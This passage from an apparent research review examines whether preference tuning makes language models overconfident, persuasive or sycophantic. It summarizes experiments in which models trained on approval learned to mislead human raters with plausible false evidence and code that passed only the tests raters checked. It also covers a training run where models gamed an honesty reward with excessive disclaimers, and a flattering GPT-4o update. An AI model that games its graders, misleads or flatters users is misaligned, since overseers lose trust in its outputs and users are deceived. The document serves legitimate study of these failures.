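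Raters did better in the second dataset, which comes from a study of teamwork. Participants forecast numerical quantities, giving a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Other participants rated 42,809 of their rationales on how much they helped the raters update their own forecasts. These ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly but significantly above the composite's 0.16. They also distinguished better forecasts from worse ones at every level, including near the top. When accuracy was measured per forecaster, the composite again had the higher correlation, at 0.46 against 0.33 for the ratings.

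Several differences could explain why raters did better the second time. They judged whether a rationale would change their own forecast, which is closer to judging accuracy than scoring a checklist is. The researchers also measured accuracy by rank within each question, which limits the effect of a few very bad forecasts. Seeing the forecasts along with the rationales might also have helped, but the researchers do not report whether these raters did. Raters still preferred longer rationales. The square root of word count correlated with helpfulness ratings at 0.53, more strongly than any other feature, and predictions from a formula fitted to the tournament's ratings correlated with the new ratings at 0.54.

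The evidence that raters reward length is strong and comes from two different groups, but the evidence that they reward confidence is weaker. The tournament's raters neither rewarded nor penalized confident language, even though it went with worse forecasts. We can't tell from their ratings whether they would have preferred a forecast of 95% to one of 80%.

### Advisers who state how sure they are

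Price and Stone (2004) tested that preference in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One gave moderate probabilities and was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave extreme probabilities and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three.

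The students also thought that the more confident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, confidence influenced how many of each adviser's judgments they believed had been on the right side of 50%. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for this assumption that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and more often right. The assumption would be a serious mistake with the measured and bold forecasters in the first section's table. Both were on the right side of 50% for eight questions out of ten, and only a score such as the Brier score shows that the bold one was worse.

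Competition can make the problem worse. The blog post *do we prefer confidence or expertise* (2011) describes an experiment by Moore in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they could buy advice from one of four other volunteers, after seeing how confident the advisers were but not their guesses. More confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This trend disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser.

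In preference tuning, raters also choose between competing answers, so the market with four advisers is the closer parallel. Asking raters to grade each forecast separately might therefore reduce the pressure toward confidence. Moore's result is only indirect evidence for this, because his advisers were people who adjusted their behavior to win customers.

Favoring a confident adviser makes sense if advisers usually know how much they know, because someone who is 95% sure then deserves more weight than someone who is 30% sure. But training also optimizes the model's stated confidence, so a model can learn to sound surer without learning anything about the world. The confidence that raters rely on then stops being informative.

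### When people can check the record

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports the experiments that come closest to separating confidence from knowledge. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their head and shoulders, spreading their probabilities over ten-pound intervals. They earned lottery tickets under a quadratic scoring rule, the family that includes the Brier score, so honest estimates earned the most tickets on average. A fictional adviser then named one interval and stated a confidence, and participants could revise their estimates. Confident advisers were about 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones about 30%. The researchers assigned confidence independently of accuracy, so confident advisers were no more likely to be right.

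In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. The accurate advisers were right about all five, and the inaccurate ones were wrong about all five. Participants then rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Confident advisers scored higher than unconfident ones if they were accurate (4.00 versus 3.67) but lower if they were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

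In the second experiment, with 377 participants, one group saw the adviser's errors for free, another did not see them, and a third could pay one lottery ticket per photograph to see them. They could win at most two tickets per photograph. Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion as how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the adviser's, as a share of the gap between the two.

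| Adviser's record | Credibility, confident vs unconfident adviser | Persuasion, confident vs unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 vs 3.62 (not significant) | 0.72 vs 0.63 (not significant) |
| For sale | no significant difference | 0.77 vs 0.54 |
| Hidden | 3.54 vs 3.20 | 0.93 vs 0.60 |

When an adviser's record was hidden, confidence raised both credibility and persuasion, and accuracy affected neither. People who rate a forecast before the outcome is known also can't see how accurate it is. When the record was freely available, accuracy mattered more than confidence, and the confident but inaccurate adviser again got the lowest credibility rating (2.39).

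Offering the record for sale did little to protect people. Only 44% of participants ever bought it, and those who needed it most were less likely to do so. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unconfident ones among people who never paid (0.83 against 0.42), but confidence made no difference among those who did. However, participants chose whether to pay, so buyers may have been more skeptical from the start.

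Confidence also affected credibility and persuasion differently. When the record was for sale, confidence moved people's estimates without significantly changing how they rated the adviser. When the record was free, overconfident advisers lost credibility, but confidence had no significant effect on persuasion. Ratings are therefore an imperfect guide to what persuades people, and findings about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

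*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result from two experiments on witness testimony. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible, because that witness had never claimed to be sure.

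In further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They propose that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match. Sah and colleagues' results suggest people only partly trust confidence before they get that evidence. An accurate and confident adviser scored 3.54 for credibility when the adviser's record was hidden and 4.41 when people could see it.

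Using a record in this way takes some skill. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six took account of how confident informants were and how often they were right, but only adults marked down informants whose confidence didn't match their accuracy. Checking a forecaster's probabilities is harder still. One wrong answer is enough to show that a witness who claimed to be certain was overconfident, but a forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten. A rater would need to tally dozens of resolved forecasts to tell that the forecaster should have been saying 80%.

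### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons argue that earlier work confused advisers who seem unsure with advice that acknowledges uncertainty. They separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) gives some of the advice's wording. An adviser might say flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, or give them a 57% chance. Either statement could come with or without the preface "I am not sure."

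The preface lowered people's ratings of the adviser's knowledge, competence and trustworthiness, as earlier research would predict, but the probability did not. Participants rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, whether it came as a percentage, a range of scores or a statement that one team was more likely to win. However, they disliked the word "probably" in advice from otherwise confident advisers. When choosing between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

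Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested what people do with such advice in a larger set of studies, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*. The 12 studies had 17,615 participants, who earned bonuses for accurate predictions. Most predicted sports results. They made their own prediction, saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser, and then usually chose which to submit. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

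In 11 of the 12 studies, people tended to follow the advice more when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This pattern held regardless of the quality of the advice or whether people knew the adviser's past performance. Unlike participants in Sah and colleagues' experiments, they accepted honest uncertainty without first seeing the adviser's record.

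These findings count against a general dislike of uncertainty, but they don't contradict Price and Stone. Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with a flat prediction or a bare best guess, while Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones, which is the choice that matters for overconfidence. Someone who knows that nobody can be sure about a baseball game might well prefer a 57% chance to "the Cubs will win" and still prefer 75% to 57%. The intervals in the 2023 studies came from past data, betting odds and similar sources, so they were roughly as wide as they should have been. The studies did not test how people respond to an overconfident adviser, who would give a narrower interval and claim the same 75% chance.

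In the approval model, *c* is probably positive for moderate probabilities when raters have no record to check, and it may shrink or turn negative as forecasts approach certainty. If so, the model's linear bonus for confidence is too simple, and training on approval might produce forecasts that are too extreme but stop short of 100%. Raters' dislike of "I am not sure" also suggests that a forecaster could gain approval by dropping such phrases from its rationale without changing its probabilities.

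### Confident wording from language models

People respond to wording in much the same way when the adviser is an AI. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) told bilingual speakers they would be working with an AI agent on 60 very hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw each question with only the opening words of the AI's answer, for example "I think it's," and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They had little to go on except the wording and their own knowledge.

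In every language tested, participants relied heavily on answers that opened with strong claims of certainty. Expressions of uncertainty made them more careful, but less so in Japanese, where hedging is common in ordinary speech. The same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. Participants also tended to trust plain answers, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, even more than emphatic ones. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that advisers lose favor by sounding unsure.

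Such trust can do harm because models can be wrong even when they sound certain. Rathi and colleagues had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. When GPT-4o expressed certainty or something close to it, it was wrong 15% of the time on average (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). Two smaller Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of such answers, which were no more accurate than their hedged ones.

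The three models date from 2024, so these error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Half of the sample answers in the prompts expressed certainty, which also affected how often the models sounded certain. The human results depend less on the choice of models, because participants were reacting to a few words of text. But those results are about trivia, and people may treat forecasts differently.

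## Does tuning on approval make models overconfident?

People who can't check an adviser's record tend to trust the more confident one, so a model tuned on their ratings might learn to overstate its confidence. To look for this effect, researchers have tested whether reward models give confident answers higher scores, compared models just before and after preference tuning, and compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with finished chatbots. Only the comparison just before and after tuning isolates the effect of preference tuning. Tests of reward models are limited because a reward model's bias may not carry over to the model trained on it.

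Nearly all of this work uses questions that already have answers, such as exam questions, so applying it to forecasts is an inference.

### Probabilities of answer letters

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave multiple-choice exam questions to the base version of GPT-4 and to the version after post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so OpenAI could compare the probability of each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The base model was well calibrated on this test and the post-trained model was clearly worse, although post-training improved GPT-4's scores on measures of factuality.

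Theory predicts good calibration in a base model. Pretraining grades a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, which is the log score, a strictly proper rule. Preference tuning instead raises the reward, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength *β* and the starting model gives answer *a* the probability *π*₀(*a*), the best tuned model gives it the probability

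$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

where *r*(*a*) is the reward. Suppose the starting model gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and these are the right probabilities. If the reward model scores A one point higher and *β* is 0.5, the tuned model gives A about 92%, even though it has learned nothing new about the question.

Always giving the likelier answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since it best serves a user who wants one answer. But the probability of the letter then no longer measures how likely the answer is to be right, only how likely the model is to write it.

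The probability a model states in words is different from the probability that it will choose those words. If a model writes "60%" every time someone asks it about the Indian tariffs, its choice of words is almost certain but its forecast is still moderate. Preference tuning could therefore ruin the calibration of letter probabilities without making any stated forecast more extreme, so the GPT-4 result is weak evidence about forecasters.

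Later work has repeated the result on other models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with several post-trained versions of it on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The base model is well calibrated and the post-trained versions are significantly overconfident. But the comparison still covers whole post-training pipelines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning on approval.

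### Separating preference tuning from the rest

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause. It compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate good answers, and one given the same imitation training and then DPO. It groups answers by meaning when measuring confidence, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. DPO is the only difference between the second and third models, so it is the likely cause.

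The paper attributes the difference to the training scores. Pretraining and imitation both use a proper score for predicting text. DPO also uses a log score, but for predicting which of two answers the rater ranked higher. A model can predict rankings well while its probabilities for the answers become less accurate. However, the evidence comes from one lineage of small models, trained on rankings from GPT-4 rather than people.

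Other parts of training can also damage calibration. The same paper predicts that calibration can break when a model reasons step by step before answering, as nearly all forecasting models now do. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts an argument by Kalai and colleagues about benchmarks. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train toward such benchmarks reward confident guessing even if nobody rates the answers. Training on resolved outcomes can also produce overconfidence.

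### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied confidence that a model states as a number, which is closer to a forecast. They first tested two existing models, each before and after preference tuning. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They used a wide range of ratings before tuning but mostly gave high ratings after it.

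The researchers suspected that the reward models caused the overconfidence. To test this, they took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They attached a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and added an instruction that explained the scale. Then they gave the reward models two copies of the same answer that differed only in the rating.

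The main tests covered ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO-trained chatbot whose probabilities can serve as rewards. Both consistently scored the high-confidence copy of an answer higher, whether the answer was originally the better or the worse of its pair. A third reward model, which the researchers later used for training, did the same with the worse answers. When the better answer had a low confidence rating and the worse one had a high rating, ArmoRM and Tulu scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without ratings.

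A reward model should score a good answer higher when it comes with high confidence, because a proper scoring rule also gives more credit for confidence in a right answer. The problem is giving extra credit for confidence in bad answers.

It is less clear that the reward models learned this fault from people. According to Leng and colleagues, the usual training data for reward models contains few requests for a confidence rating and few answers that include one. The reward models may have generalized from something similar, such as confident wording in the answers raters chose, or they may treat a low number next to the word "confidence" as a sign of a bad answer.

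### Two corrections and what they change

Leng and colleagues then trained their own models and tried two corrections. Both build on PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in standard preference tuning.

PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, with a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer. It trains the model to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence copy for the better answer, and the reverse for the worse answer.

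PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. A program removes the confidence rating from the answer, gets the reward *r̂* for what remains, and compares it with a running average *r̄* of recent rewards. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r}-\bar{r})\left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the average reward is 0, a reward of 1 becomes 1.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.2 when it states 10%. A reward of −1 becomes −1.8 at 90% and −0.2 at 10%. Stating higher confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above the average.

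The researchers trained versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts and tested them on six sets of questions. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The published results don't include average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and error gives an estimate of average confidence. AUC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

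| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 72% | 0.21 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | nearly 100% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 89% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.58 |

In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered the calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons across six datasets, with and without written reasoning, although they write that it made calibration worse. On CommonsenseQA, confidence barely changed while accuracy rose closer to it. For Mistral-7B, the error rose in five of six comparisons on three of the datasets, but always by less than 0.015.

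The models were also badly overconfident before any preference tuning, so approval can't have caused all of their overconfidence. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the untuned Llama model got only 12% right when it answered without writing out its working, yet its calibration error of 0.86 implies an average confidence of about 98%.

The run in the table's third row is more troubling. A quarter of its single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence, but it used the original, biased reward model. Calibration error ended up higher than before tuning in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B. In ordinary PPO, the prompts don't ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model's bias toward high ratings rarely applies. When they do, training can directly raise the number the model states. A forecaster states a probability in every answer, so this run more closely resembles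 training a forecaster on approval. It is also the best evidence that a biased reward model can make stated confidence less well calibrated.

Both corrections had lower error than ordinary PPO on all six datasets when Llama3-8B answered directly, and neither did much harm to its general abilities as a chatbot. But on CommonsenseQA, they made the models less confident overall without raising the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

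PPO-C also has a theoretical flaw. For any given answer, the adjusted reward is linear in *s*, like the linear score in the section on theory. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting full confidence in answers expected to score above average and none in any others, so the formula never favors an honest report of 70%. Both corrections also tie confidence to the reward model's rating of an answer, without using the correct answers to the questions. A forecaster corrected this way would learn to be confident when its rationale is the kind that raters like, which in the geopolitical tournament had little to do with accuracy.

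### Reward models and the people they imitate

A reward model can also score answers higher for features that its raters don't prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority view with which answer each of four reward models scored higher. They call disagreement between the two "miscalibration," but the term here does not refer to the calibration of probabilities.

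The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, which is worse than chance. They chose the jargon-filled and vague versions far more often than people did. For length, they chose the padded version about 60% of the time and also disagreed with people substantially. They came closest to human judgment on list formatting, with about 15% disagreement. They chose answers that agreed with the user about as often as people did, but commercial chatbots acting as judges chose those answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

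The training data is part of the explanation. In a sample of the human choices used to train these reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people picked it 54.4% of the time. This preference is slight, and the answers with jargon may also have had better content. Across all five features, a feature's strength had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the controlled pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The reward model apparently learned strong preferences from weak patterns in its data.

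Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test stated confidence, but their results make it risky to infer human preferences from a reward model. Raters may like confidence only mildly, or not at all, and a model tuned on their choices could still become overconfident. If so, more careful raters would not fully solve the problem. The researchers reduced the average disagreement between reward models and people from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training examples in which the padded, vague or flattering version loses. PPO-M uses the same idea.

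The preference for vague rationales could also work against overconfidence. A rationale with many general claims says little that is specific, and a reward model that scores such text highly doesn't obviously favor an extreme probability at the end of it.

### Opposite shifts in different model families

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested whether probabilities lean in a consistent direction. They wrote 60 scenarios and asked 16 models, in separate prompts, for the probability of a good outcome and of its opposite, such as passing an exam and not passing it. The two answers should add up to 100%. If *s*⁺ is the answer for the good outcome and *s*⁻ the answer for the bad one, both in percent, the score is

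$$\text{skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-) = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

The paper calls a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models were optimistic, with average skews from +4.2 to +16.6. The two pessimistic models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were both from Anthropic. When a scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the skew vanished.

The labels are misleading because the formula treats good and bad outcomes alike. A model gets a skew of +20 whether it gives success 70% and failure 50% or the reverse. A very optimistic model that always gave success 90% and failure 10% would get zero. The paper's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a skew of −15 and would count as pessimistic. Skew measures whether a model's answers to a question and its opposite add up to more or less than 100%.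 In the paper's breakdown, for example, GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged above 50% for both good and bad outcomes.

Skew therefore tests coherence. It can't measure accuracy, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. It can't detect overconfidence either, since answers of 95% and 5% are coherent even if the event happens half the time. And because Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50%, the score would miss much of the hedging that forecasting systems show on live questions.

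The test is still useful for checking whether post-training always moves probabilities the same way. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions.

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
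| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

All five Qwen pairs shifted down, which the paper describes as becoming less optimistic, while all four Llama pairs shifted up, or became more optimistic. This suggests that post-training has no single built-in direction of drift. Post-training didn't reliably improve coherence either. Three Qwen models moved closer to zero, but the other two and three of the four Llama models moved away from it.

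This is strong evidence against a universal shift in skew but weaker evidence against a universal drift toward overconfidence, because both families could have become more extreme without the score showing it. Models in one family also share much of their post-training, so the nine matching results are closer to two independent observations. Some base models also had trouble with the answer format, and only 58% to 63% of answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models and 11% from the Mistral one were readable.

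Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the difference comes from the rewards, because Qwen's developers gave more weight to truthfulness and Llama's to helpfulness. Comparisons of whole pipelines can't test this. If it is right, what raters look for matters more than whether a developer uses ratings at all.

Users can correct a model's skew without retraining it by asking the question both ways and averaging *s*⁺ with 100 − *s*⁻. This removes any skew that affects both answers equally. For the startup, the average is 77.5%.

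### Stated confidence in current models

Some recent models are overconfident and others underconfident, even when they state their confidence as a number and researchers can check the answers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a piece of writing and asked who wrote it and how confident they were, from 0 to 1. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. The table covers recently published stories, research papers, Reddit comments and peer reviews.

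| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% |

On average, the two Claude models were underconfident and the other four were overconfident, GPT-6.1 Sol slightly and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash very much so. DeepSeek gave a confidence of at least 25% for 72% of its answers, and only 7% of those were right. Claude Fable 5.2 gave a confidence that high for 25% of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

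Post-training is only one possible reason for these differences. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly less confident than Claude Opus 5.5, yet it counts as overconfident because it recognized fewer authors. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends as much on its skill at the task as on how confident it sounds. DeepSeek would have been overconfident here even at a third of its stated confidence.

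Desai and colleagues did not test the models' base versions, so the study can't show how preference tuning changed any of them. It does show that a current chatbot can be underconfident after post-training, at least on a task where most of its guesses are wrong.

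## Does tuning on approval reward persuasion and agreement?

A model can win approval by writing a more convincing rationale for the same probability, or by siding with the rater. Most experiments on persuasion use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how often people accept a wrong answer. Agreement is easier than persuasion to test on forecasts, because researchers can measure it without knowing the correct answer.

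### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on persuasion, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

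The training rewards stood in for human approval. For reading, the researchers ran the training twice with different reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated the choices of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

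People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task. The answers came from before and after this training, and the judges did not know which version had written each one. The 35 freelancers judging reading answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students judging programs had ten minutes. Approval rose in all three comparisons, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
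|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it measures persuasion most directly. The tuned reading model produced more plausible false evidence and more consistent arguments for its wrong answers. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that raters thought of.

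Raters also reported how sure they were, and after the training more of them accepted wrong reading answers with 100% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these reports as true probabilities, because they paid raters in a way that discouraged doubt. The payments in the programming task were an improper scoring rule that rewarded overconfidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater who thought a program was equally likely to be right or wrong therefore expected $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure".

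In a run closer to outcome training, described in an appendix, the researchers trained the same models on correctness alone, then had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than after training on approval. The reading model's arguments were often so unconvincing that raters chose "unsure", because the reward hadn't depended on the argument. A forecaster trained only on outcomes could have the same problem, giving good probabilities with unconvincing rationales.

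### When the grader can check the answer

The reading results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), from an average of about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models that graded it never saw the story, so they couldn't recognize a right answer and could reward little except a convincing argument.

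Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the story text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check a long text in a few minutes either.

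The repaired experiment is more realistic for ordinary chatbots, and it suggests that training on approval can teach a model to be right when the grader has the evidence. Forecasting falls between the two experiments, since a rater can check a rationale's facts but not the outcome. The flawed experiment may therefore be a reasonable analogy for the part of a forecast that nobody can check yet, although it was not intended as one.

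Neither side has settled how much persuasion results from training in that situation. In the run without story text, Chandna and colleagues no longer saw accuracy fall as reward rose, which they took as a sign that the model had stopped exploiting its grader. But a model can become more persuasive at constant accuracy, and they did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming experiment. The software for that experiment had cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

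Training can also teach a model to exploit a grader's preference for caution. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training run that Anthropic rolled back after its models learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. If raters of forecasts like humility, a model could learn to fill its rationale with caveats without changing the probability.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

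A rater who judges a forecast in January has different information from one who judges it in March, after the event. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this difference affects training, using a shopping assistant instead of a forecaster. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, with some details missing, and the customer had to ask about them. A typical customer wanted a television with 8K resolution.

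A larger language model played the customer. It talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy, and chose which of two assistants had served it better. In one version of the training, it chose right after the conversation, while in the other it was first shown whether the product it had bought met its requirement. Each version used 10,000 comparisons.

Training on immediate judgments raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but made their purchases worse. In one example, the assistant trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when neither did. The assistant trained on later judgments correctly said that none of the three met the 8K requirement.

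The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the assistant again. Utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid.

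| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants look equally good on immediate ratings alone. A developer who used the same kind of rating for training and testing would have no reason to prefer the better one. This is stronger evidence about persuasion than the reading experiment, because the assistant knew the relevant facts and real people paid attention to the results. However, the judgments used in training came from a language model, and the participants were choosing among invented products.

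The comparison resembles the choice between approval and outcomes, but simulating a shop is much easier than simulating the future. The simulator only has to report whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would have to predict whether two governments will sign a trade deal. A forecaster trained on a Brier score against these simulated outcomes does best by copying the simulator's probability. If the evidence supports 60% and the simulator draws "yes" 75% of the time, the forecaster reports 75%, and its expected score on real outcomes worsens from 0.24 to about 0.26.

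The main theoretical appeal of simulation is that it removes one incentive for persuasion. A persuasive rationale can change what a rater expects to happen, but it can't change the result of a simulator that doesn't take the rationale as input. Liang and colleagues show that this benefit holds even when the simulator is inaccurate. Simulated outcomes could therefore reduce the reward for persuasion while teaching the forecaster the simulator's mistakes. The researchers also caution that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect, which are common in geopolitics.

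Telling raters the outcome doesn't make their ratings a proper score unless they also use a formula that rewards honest probabilities. Suppose raters learn the result and then give marks in proportion to the probability the forecaster assigned to it. Their ratings are then the linear score from the section on theory, under which a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely does best by saying 100%.

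### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Most of the work on it builds on Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues observed models shifting their answers when users signaled disagreement. As Phan and colleagues summarize the proposed cause, people's preference judgments sometimes reward agreeable answers, and optimizing a model against those judgments can further reduce its truthfulness.

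The clearest public case is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

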